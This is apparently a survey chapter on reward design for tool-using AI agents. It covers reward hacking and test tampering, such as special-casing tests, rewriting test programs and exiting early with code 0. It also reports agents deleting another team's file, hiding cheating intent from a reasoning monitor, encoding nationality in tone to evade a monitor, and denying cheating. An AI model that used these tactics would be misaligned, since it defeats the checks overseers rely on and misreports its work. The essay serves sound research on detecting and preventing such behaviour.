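Zhao, Cao and Hu tested step scores on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model they trained to edit film trailers. Depending on the task, the agent had to choose shots to fit a brief, put shuffled shots in order, trim them to length, or add sound and transitions to a rough cut. It could inspect the pictures and sound with eight media tools. The training tasks came from 43 films and the test tasks from six others.

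A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each step three times, and the researchers averaged its scores. They then combined two advantages:

advantage of a step = advantage of the final result + λ × advantage of the step score

The second term compares a step with the same-numbered step in other attempts at the task. λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates in one training run and fell from 0.5 to 0 between updates 20 and 30 in another.

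| Training reward | Overall score | Score for sound and transitions | Calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Final result and step scores, fixed λ | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Final result and step scores, λ faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed λ, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the final result fell. The agent inspected more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. Each of these habits looks sensible when a judge considers one step at a time. But the agent made three times as many calls as the one trained only on results, and in 44% of attempts it hit a budget limit before finishing.

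Zhao and colleagues suggest that the behaviors the judge preferred helped at first but did harm once the agent overdid them. Gradually phasing out the step scores preserved much of the early benefit.

Fading has drawbacks, though. The researchers chose updates 20 to 30 for the fade after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a different task would probably need a different schedule. The agent still made nearly twice as many calls as the one trained on results alone. On the three shorter kinds of task, the extra judging raised the average score only from 0.559 to 0.568.

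The larger gain, on sound and transitions, is also the hardest to verify. The final score for that task came entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is related to the model that judged the steps, so part of the gain could reflect biases the two models share. The researchers tested each trained agent four times, which measures how much scores vary between tests but not between training runs.

### Bonuses for using a tool

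A simpler scheme adds a small reward whenever the agent uses a tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tried this with models that can crop and enlarge part of a detailed image to answer questions about it. They had good reason to want more calls. Of 100 questions that one trained model still got wrong without calling the tool, they judged that it should have called the tool in 82.

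In one experiment, any response that both called the tool and answered correctly received an extra 0.1 reward. Qwen2.5-VL, the older of the two models tested, then called the tool much more often, including on questions it could already answer without it. Calls that corrected a wrong answer became more common, but so did calls that made a right answer wrong. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it to use the tool.

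The bonus had this effect even though wrong answers never earned it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p without the tool and q with it. Its expected reward is p without a call and 1.1q with one, so calling the tool gives a higher expected reward whenever q is above about 0.91p. If the model is right 90% of the time without the tool and 83% of the time with it, calling the tool raises its expected reward from 0.90 to 0.913 but lowers its accuracy.

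Calling the tool also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. Of 99 persistent errors in which Qwen2.5-VL did call the tool, 52 came from cropping the wrong area. In another 37, the crop contained the evidence but the model still answered incorrectly. A bonus for calling the tool doesn't directly train the model to crop the right area or to answer correctly from the crop.

Without any bonus, an agent may stop using its tool, as Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* when they trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems with a program that runs code. The model's early code often failed because it didn't import a module or print the result, and the model soon went back to reasoning in text.

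When they rewarded calls throughout training, the opposite problem appeared. The agent made more and more calls, ran out of room for its final answer and lost accuracy. Their solution combines a cap with a fading weight:

reward = result + μ × min(1, 0.1 × number of calls) + format reward

The result reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the format reward is at most 0.1. The weight μ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps.

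The cap ensures that a failed attempt with many calls never scores higher than a success with none. But an agent can't be sure of succeeding when it chooses how to work, and at full weight the capped bonus can still reward it for accepting a lower chance of success. Ignoring the format reward, an agent with a 90% chance of success and two calls expects 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. With ten calls and a 51% chance, it expects 0.02 + 1.0 = 1.02, a higher reward despite a loss of 39 percentage points in accuracy. A lower cap would reduce this problem, but it would also give a struggling beginner less incentive to keep using the tool.

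Fading the bonus removes this incentive by the end of training. Qin and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the fading bonus. All the agents also learned from replays of their own successful attempts. The bonus raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 problems from 56.9% to 60.1%, but it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a simulated household task from 90.6% to 85.2%.

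Agents can also keep a habit after the reward that created it ends. Agents trained with this method to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia still made more than 14 calls per question, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the early reward. These agents scored slightly higher on average than agents trained by an earlier method, 40.7 against 38.5 for the smaller model and 49.3 against 49.1 for the larger.

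### Matching a reference solution

If a developer has a correct sequence of calls for each training task, the reward can measure how much of it the agent reproduces. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, do this with 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, which together offer 343 tools. Their reward includes

coverage = reference calls matched in the right order / all reference calls

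A call matches if it uses the right tool and supplies all the required kinds of argument. A smaller term checks the arguments' values. Another term, validity, is the average score over all calls. Each call earns a third of a point for naming a real tool, a third for giving arguments of the right type and a third for running without error.

Rewarding coverage alone encourages an agent to make extra calls. Suppose the reference has four calls, and the agent knows three of them but can't decide between two tools for the fourth. If it guesses, its expected coverage is 7/8. If it calls both, its coverage is 1. Another term discourages extra calls by measuring the share of calls that use a tool from the reference. But with the weights Abdelaziz and colleagues chose, and ignoring argument values, calling both tools still earns 1.16 on average, compared with 1.11 for guessing.

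They therefore charge for calls beyond a budget B:

charge = 0.5 × (calls − B) / B, if calls exceed B

For a four-call task, the budget is six, which leaves room for two exploratory calls. Making twelve calls would result in a penalty of 0.5. This penalty has a weight of 0.15, so it subtracts only 0.075 from a total reward that can reach 1.3. The penalty still shrank towards zero during training in three of the four models, so those agents learned to stay closer to the budget.

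To see how much the slack matters, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained their smallest model under other rules and compared its scores on three tests of tool use.

| Charge for excess calls | Multi-step calls (BFCL) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Individual skills (T-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with 50% slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No charge | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

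On two of the tests, a budget with no slack led to worse results than no penalty. An agent often needs to look something up before it can act, and a tight budget penalizes it for doing so. But the differences on the first test may be partly noise. When Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the reward the same but generated the training data with a different language model, the score on that test fell from 29.0 to 22.6.

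The budget also requires the developer to know how many calls a task should take, which nobody knows for open-ended web searches. For these, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a penalty that starts only after a set number of rounds and then grows steadily. A separate, capped penalty applies when the agent repeats a recent search or rereads a page. Repetition is easier to recognise as waste than length, but rereading a page may be useful if it has changed.

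An agent scored against a reference solution also gets less reward if it completes the task by a different route, even a shorter one. Any list of approved actions has the same drawback.

### When the right number of calls is zero

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stop an attempt as soon as the agent makes a malformed tool call, and they give the agent a reward of −1. Stopping early saves computing time. Otherwise, the agent earns 1 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 for anything else. They suspect that this format reward made one of their agents worse at telling users when no available tool can do what they ask.

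Wang and colleagues' agents became much better at making calls. But on questions that test whether a model wrongly invents or forces a call, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The researchers think their format rule is the likely cause, because it always encourages tool use and penalizes refusals. The rule can't be the whole explanation, since the scores of their smaller and larger models barely changed under it.

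Abdelaziz and colleagues include 1,122 training examples in which the only rewarded response is to make no tool call. Such examples are easy to score, but they have to resemble the impossible requests that real users make. Otherwise the agent may learn to recognise the examples instead of learning when a tool is unsuitable.

### Grading only the failures

Another repair leaves successful attempts alone and uses a judge to rank the failures. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the judge has a checklist for each task, and an attempt's partial score is the share of items it satisfies. For successful attempts, the advantage depends only on the result. For failed ones, it is

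advantage = advantage of the result + 0.5 × advantage of the partial score

where the second term compares the attempt only with other failures. A successful attempt has already satisfied the whole checklist, so adding its partial score would count the same achievement twice.

Suppose one attempt in a group of four succeeds, and the other three satisfy 80%, 50% and 20% of the checklist.

| Attempt | Advantage of the result | Half the advantage of the partial score | Total |
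|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.5 | not used | +1.5 |
| Failure, 80% complete | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Failure, 50% complete | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Failure, 20% complete | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Training now discourages the worst failure most and does not discourage the near miss. The scheme also lets the agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails, which would otherwise have no effect. An agent that succeeds gains nothing from extra steps that merely impress the judge, so this design removes one bad incentive found in the video-editing study's fixed-weight scheme.

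But the judge has the most influence where the agent is weakest. In a group with no successes, only the partial score separates the attempts, so an agent that can't yet do the task could learn to satisfy the checklist without getting closer to finishing. In a larger group, where each failure's penalty is smaller, a near miss can even get a positive advantage, so training reinforces a failed attempt. The checklist also has to divide the task sensibly, because if nine of ten items concern preparation, an agent that prepares thoroughly but never acts will look 90% successful.

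### Rewarding only completion

Earlier projects had rewarded format, matching tool names and arguments, and the share of calls that ran successfully. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, reject all these intermediate rewards, arguing that such a complex reward may discourage an agent from trying things out. Their agent earns 1 if it completes the task according to its instructions and 0 otherwise. It can take any route, and tidy syntax or extra calls don't raise its reward, although it could still hack the check on the finished task.

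In one study, agents were trained to handle retail and airline requests by talking to customers, played by GPT-4o, and changing records in a real database. The success rate of the largest model (32 billion parameters) rose from 50.2% to 67.3% on a separate set of retail tasks and from 23.5% to 45.4% on airline tasks. The agents also made fewer calls to a calculator and to a tool for writing down their thoughts, although the reward did not penalize calls.

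These results show that a reward for completion can be enough. They don't show that step rewards would have done worse, because *MUA-RL* didn't train an otherwise identical agent with step rewards. The video-editing study made that comparison, and it supports *MUA-RL*'s position for tasks of moderate length. Rewarding only the result did nearly as well as the best alternative on editing tasks that took 30 to 40 steps, but clearly worse on those that took more than 60. Attempts in *MUA-RL* averaged about 21 to 23 turns.

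A reward for completion also works only if the agent sometimes completes the task. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained their models on about 2,000 example conversations, which human experts and another language model had checked. Without this preparation, the largest model still improved at customer service, reaching 61.6% on retail tasks and 41.0% on airline tasks. But on the test of multi-step calls it scored 19.3%, no better than before any training, while the prepared model reached 28.4%.

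Even then, the researchers had to simplify what counted as completion. The original tasks also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. The agents had trouble learning to use the tools under that requirement, so the researchers dropped it. During training, an agent could earn full reward for making the right database changes without answering the customer's question.

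## Tool-using agents: rewarding the state left behind

An agent rewarded only for completing its task can choose its own route, but its reward doesn't depend on anything the final check leaves out. The customer-service agents could earn full reward by changing the right database records, even if they didn't answer the customer's question. A bug-fixing agent can often also edit the tests that determine its reward.

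### How graders check the result

A unit test runs one piece of a program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The test program ends with an exit code, a number that is 0 if nothing went wrong, and the grader turns this into a reward of 1 or 0. Unit tests can be repeated quickly and with little compute, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

For tasks such as refunds and bookings, the grader can compare the records the agent left in the database with those a correct solution would leave. Suppose a customer wants to return one of the two items in an order. A check of the refund alone would pass an agent that also cancelled the other item. Comparing every record would catch the cancellation, but it would also fail a correct agent over a harmless difference, such as the wording of an internal note, unless the designer excludes that field.

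A third method tests whether a running service works. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 repair tasks on live copies of business software, including an online shop and a workplace chat system. Each task starts with a fault, such as a bad memory limit or database permission, and the agent has an hour to fix it. After the agent stops, a program keeps sending ordinary traffic for 180 seconds, measures delays, errors and the share of requests that succeed, and compares these with readings from a healthy copy.

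A second set of checks covers how the agent achieved the recovery. The program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the agent changed only what the task permitted and that protected data is intact. The agent can't see any of these checks and must pass all of them. Fu, Drabla and colleagues also confirmed that a known repair passes each task and that doing nothing fails.

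### A real repair and its substitutes

Suppose a gym's membership program calculates renewal dates by adding 1 to the year. For a member who joined on 29 February 2028, it tries to create 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and crashes. The gym wants 28 February in such cases, and a test checks that the program returns 28 February 2029 for this member. An agent assigned to fix the bug can edit every file it sees, and it gets a reward of 1 if the test program exits with code 0.

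The table shows the results of three versions of the check. The first runs the tests as the agent left them. The second restores the original tests and test program, and the third adds tests with other leap days.

| What the agent does | Tests as left | Originals restored | Other dates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 28 February whenever the next year has no 29 February | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a special case for 29 February 2028 only | Pass | Pass | Fail |
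| Deletes the test, or rewrites it to expect a crash | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Changes the test program so that it always reports success | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Returns an object that the computer treats as equal to any date | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Makes the renewal code end the whole test run early with exit code 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the action in the first row repairs the program. The actions in the last two rows defeat even the added tests, because the agent's code runs in the same process as the comparison. The grader can prevent this by running the agent's code in a separate process, reading its answer as plain text and requiring a result for every test. The agent must also be unable to read the added tests, or it can copy the expected dates into its code.

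Writing a special case is only reward hacking, while deleting the test or changing the test program is also reward tampering. According to *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), models taking an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, edited tests, redefined comparisons and wrote special cases.

If the grader runs the tests as the agent left them, every row earns the same reward, and training favours whichever method passes most often. Suppose the agent's attempts at a real repair succeed 60% of the time, while a special case always passes. Repairing then earns 0.6 on average and special-casing earns 1. If the grader catches a share c of special cases and gives them 0, special-casing earns 1 − c on average, so repairing earns more once c exceeds 0.4. On a harder task, where only 10% of repairs succeed, the grader would have to catch more than 90% of special cases.

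When a test contains a mistake, correct code fails it, so the agent has even less reason to solve the problem honestly. Tests can also be too lenient. SWE-bench is a widely used collection of real software problems, and Fu, Drabla and colleagues cite an analysis of it in which 7.8% of patches counted as correct although they failed the developers' own tests.

An agent may also target something far outside the files of its task. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

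### Damage elsewhere

Even if the grader measures the requested result perfectly and the agent can't interfere with the measurement, the agent can still damage something the grader doesn't measure. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. A check on free space would have measured the space correctly and passed the agent.

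The other team's loss of work doesn't help the agent earn reward, so the agent has no reason to cause it, but it has no reason to avoid it either. The designer could add a penalty for the loss only if they had thought of the other team beforehand.

In *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting in a way the task did not permit in 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts. Records show what it changed in 439 of these. In 261 it changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, in 57 it changed the right setting by too much, and in another 51 it changed protected settings on the database server.

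These failures can be accidental. An agent that is unsure where a fault lies may try several changes and forget to reverse the ones that didn't help. A reward that depended only on the recovery would reinforce this careless search along with the repair.

A list of permitted changes catches this kind of damage, but someone has to write the list for every task. Forbidding all other changes would be simpler, but a real repair sometimes needs a change the designer didn't foresee. The robot experiment with the drawers had the same problem, because a rule against moving any other object eliminated most of the successes.

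Users' complaints suggest that damage is a common problem outside tests too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports and test tampering in 1.2%. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice a missing folder than an altered test, so the true gap between the two rates may be much smaller.

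### Repairs that last only until the check

Suppose a program leaks 10 MB of memory per minute and has 1,000 MB free, so it crashes after 100 minutes. Restarting it clears the memory and gives it another 100 minutes. A three-minute check can't distinguish the restart from a repair. Waiting more than 100 minutes would reveal the difference, but doing that after each of thousands of training attempts would take a lot of time.

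Triggering the fault again is often faster than waiting for it to recur. Restarting the service helps in a different case, where the agent has changed a setting in the running program but not in the file the program reads at startup. In 782 of the failures in *Incident-Arena*, the change was in place when the agent declared the task complete but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Some of these attempts are also among the 448 with forbidden changes.

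The agents often stopped too soon as well. In 756 failures, the service was still outside its normal range when the agent declared success. A backlog of jobs might still be clearing, or the fault might have left duplicate records that nobody had removed.

The same data show how rewarding agents for matching a reference solution would have differed from rewarding them for the result. Fu, Drabla and colleagues had usable records of the agents' actions in 2,967 attempts.

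| Actions taken | Attempts | Passed the checks | Failed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action in the reference solution | 1,638 | 966 | 672 |
| Only some of them, or none | 1,329 | 73 | 1,256 |

A grader that checked only for the reference actions would have given full marks to 672 attempts that left the service broken, unsafe or not yet recovered. In 38 of these, the agent had corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. The same grader would have marked down the 73 attempts that succeeded through other actions. A penalty for extra calls would lower the reward for some harmful later changes, but it would also discourage the agent from checking whether the service had recovered.

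More reasoning did little to help. The eight models with five effort settings passed 39.2% of attempts at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance. The average cost of an attempt rose by a factor of 2.3.

A designer might want to separate honest mistakes from temporary fixes that the agent knew to be temporary. Fu, Drabla and colleagues had language models look for deliberate exploitation in the records, but the models sometimes disagreed badly with one another. The checks on the service fail a temporary fix whether or not the agent knew it was temporary.

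### What training on a flawed check can teach

Researchers use two kinds of experiments on cheating to answer different questions. In a training experiment, they change a model with rewards or examples and then examine what it has learned. In a behavioural test, they tell a finished model what counts as success and record what it does, without further training.

In an experiment published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat. Its misbehaviour scores began to rise on all six other evaluations around the point where it cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts. The researchers compared this run with another that discouraged cheating in the same environments.

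This suggests that a model trained on a flawed test can learn more than how to pass it. But the synthetic documents prepared the model for what followed, so the experiment is better evidence of what cheating leads to than of how often ordinary training produces cheating.

Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026 with a study of reward-seeking models. According to Faisal, it found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in July 2026 that training can increase how much a model reasons about its grader. An agent may need such reasoning to work out what counts as finished, so the reasoning isn't cheating. But it could lead the agent to a weakness in the test that it would seldom find by trial and error.

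Training a model on examples of cheating can have a similar effect, even without any reward. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to imitate cheating that did little harm. The cheating carried over to scenarios where it required serious harm and evading oversight. The models may have recognised that they were being tested, which makes the result hard to apply to real work.

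Other researchers have had trouble producing the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, possibly because cheating doesn't readily generalise from one problem to another in the Qwen 3 models they used. When they trained models on examples instead, it generalised much more readily in the GPT-OSS family. How far cheating spreads seems to depend on the model as well as the flaw in the test.

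Penalising the cheats that a monitor detects may not solve the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, recounts a 2025 experiment in which a second program checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made its verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. The penalty had made the visible reasoning part of the measured outcome, and the model learned to change what it wrote there.

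### What models do when told how they will be judged

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that models cheated in behavioural tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code, though they disavowed such methods when asked. Researchers have since measured how often models cheat depending on the instructions they are given.

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In some versions, the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. All the agents in the table used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and none had yet seen another agent's work.

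| Condition | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| In a team, told that passing code is accepted | 133 of 408 (33%) |
| Alone, told that passing code is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, without that sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The sentence about acceptance describes the measured outcome, while the rule describes what the designer wants. When the two conflicted, a substantial minority of agents pursued the measured outcome. Vaid's experiments involved no training, so they don't show where this tendency came from.

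Seeing another agent's work had a larger effect. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid then changed the label to test whether agents were responding to permission or just copying a method that worked. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still cheated without it.

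A stricter grader didn't stop the cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. To keep agents from repeating a rejected cheat, a developer would probably do better to remove its code from the record than to label it. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second.

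Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents whose work was unlabelled, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

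Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test. The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Telling an agent not to cheat

Ghosh used tasks from ImpossibleBench that no honest solution can pass. Half have one test that expects a wrong answer, and the other half have two tests that contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. All these passes came from tasks with one wrong test, and each time the model had made its code return the wrong answer that the test expected. None kept an edited test, although the set-up allowed it.

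Frustration doesn't seem to explain the cheating. The agents read the test, saw the conflict and wrote code to pass. In 16 of 55 cheats, including some from a later condition, the agent wrote the special case before running any test. A longer run of failures didn't predict cheating better than chance.

One extra sentence in the instructions made a large difference. Ghosh tried several on the same 60 tasks.

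| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Honest passes on ordinary versions of the tasks did not measurably change. The simple prohibition worked at least as well as the notices about being watched, which suggests that much of the cheating came from uncertainty about what the user wanted. Notices without any mention of special cases also worked, so some of the cheating may have come from a low chance of being caught.

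Prohibitions have worked less well elsewhere. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rate fell from an initial 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. Some models also searched the web less for published answers and probed the test's own infrastructure more. Before the prohibition, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

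Task difficulty also matters, as we would expect from the gym example. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer to a word puzzle, and recorded when agents used them. Agents generally cheated more as the games became harder. Forbidding cheating reduced the rate for all five models tested, but not to zero. Threatening to replace the model if it lost had little effect, though two models cheated less.

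How often a model exploited one loophole was a poor guide to how often it exploited another. OpenAI's o3 used the hidden answers in 29.1% of its trials but never read its opponent's secret instructions. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, used the answers in 10% and read the instructions in 60%. A model's overall cheating rate therefore depends heavily on which loopholes the tester includes.

Agents also break rules to meet business targets. Intelligibberish's *Gemini Leads AI Models in Violating Safety Constraints* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 40 scenarios in areas such as clinical trials and finance. In one version of each scenario, the agent has orders to reach a target regardless of data integrity, while in the other it is only under pressure to perform. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though both models now have successors.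 The two versions test for different faults, because an agent that obeys a bad order may never falsify data on its own initiative.

Asking an agent afterward whether it cheated gives mixed results. In Ghosh's study, agents asked for a final report named the special case in all 55 cheats, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unasked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

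### Rates in December 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched a public comparison in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios to cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The example of the deleted shared file comes from this test. The figures for the GPT-6.2 models and Gemini 4 Neon are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others are from Faisal's report on it.

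| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Models from the same company also differ greatly, as the two Gemini models show. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) argued in September that models increasingly cheat on tests. Gray Swan's results suggest that at least some developers have since released capable models that seldom cheat on this set of tasks.

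These rates may not apply to ordinary work. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on about a third as many tasks when it expected a reviewer, so a model could cheat less often in an obvious test than in an unsupervised job. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Opus 5.5, at least, had fairly consistently low cheating rates: 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible tasks, 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and none of Vaid's 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. But it failed 46% of its repair attempts in *Incident-Arena*. An agent can fail there without cheating if it stops before the service recovers, changes the wrong setting or makes a repair that disappears at the next restart.

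## Approving actions for their expected results

An agent rewarded for passing a check on results can earn full reward for a repair that lasts only until the next restart, and an agent rewarded for tool calls can earn its bonus without repairing anything. Designers can instead train the agent on an overseer's approval. The agent is still rewarded for its action, but the overseer has to predict the action's consequences to score it.

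Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. At each step, such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly. Suppose the bug-fixing agent proposes an edit to the gym's renewal program, and the overseer rates it 0.8 because they expect it to stop the crash. The agent keeps the 0.8 even if the edit doesn't work. Deleting the test would make the test run pass, but an overseer who reads that proposal can see that the program would still crash. The overseer has to recognise a good proposal but doesn't have to list the right actions in advance.

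### Crediting one step at a time

Approval offers less protection if training adds up the scores from a whole attempt, because an early action can then pay off by making later scores easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore changed how much of the future each action gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a, in state s at step t, that maximises

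r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

The later terms teach an agent to plan, but they also teach it to prepare a reward hack several steps ahead. Myopic optimisation drops them and keeps only

r(sₜ, aₜ)

This is the same as setting γ to 0. A bug-fixing agent trained this way would have no reason to open a file, since opening a file fixes nothing by itself. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, restores the foresight by adding the overseer's approval A:

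r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Opening the right file now earns reward because the overseer can see why it helps.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward when the program passes those tests.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Expected score for the program | Total |
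|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but very easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is higher, while MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.8 and so favours the thorough ones. MONA then trains the programming step on the program's score, without crediting any of it to the tests.

MONA can work even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick. If both sets of tests scored 0.9, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would favour the easy ones by 0.4. A plan that the overseer doesn't understand can still bring a high reward later, but the steps that prepare for it earn no extra reward. The protection fails if the overseer prefers the easy tests, perhaps because simple tests contain fewer mistakes.

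Farquhar and colleagues call the easy-test trick multi-step reward hacking, because it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action under review.

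### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first task, the agent wrote tests and then a program. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, which was told to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.

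Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a program could pass them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote much better programs. Both agents tried the trick during training, so the MONA agent didn't avoid it just because it never found it.

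In the second task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers generated the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

The agent with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote a summary praising her low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote a summary warning that she had very little disposable income. The MONA agent achieved about the best score possible without using nationality,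 and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

This result is weaker evidence about monitors than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent with ordinary training still hid it in the tone. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions, rather than pressure from the monitor, may have produced most of the hidden signalling.

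The third task was a gridworld with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the attempt ends when the camera detects a block going in. An agent can get both blocks into the hole by first pushing one into the camera's line of sight. This earns a higher total score than pushing in just one block, as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

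The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of future steps it got credit for. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single block as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with heavy noise, agents with some intermediate horizons learned the task without learning to block the camera.

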